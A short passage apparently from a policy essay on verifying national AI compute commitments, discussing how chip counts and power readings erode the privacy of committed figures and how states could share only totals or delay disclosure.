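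All of this outside evidence reduces privacy. If rivals know that the second facility has 18,000 chips, they can narrow the range for its hidden figure from 0–1,000 units to 0–280. If they also know that it drew 22 megawatts on average, they can lower the upper limit to about 244, close to the true figure of 240. They still cannot rule out a figure as low as 50, because the chips might have been waiting for data, but the commitment hides much less than it would without this evidence.

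States can limit this loss by sharing only totals. The ceiling requires only the national number of chips, and the power check requires only the combined reading for all sites. An inspection agency could visit each facility and report just the sums, though the other states would have to trust the agency, as they do in nuclear inspections. States could also delay the openings. A state may not mind revealing in 2030 what one facility did in the spring of 2027, and the prospect of exposure three years later may still deter a government that expects to be in power then.
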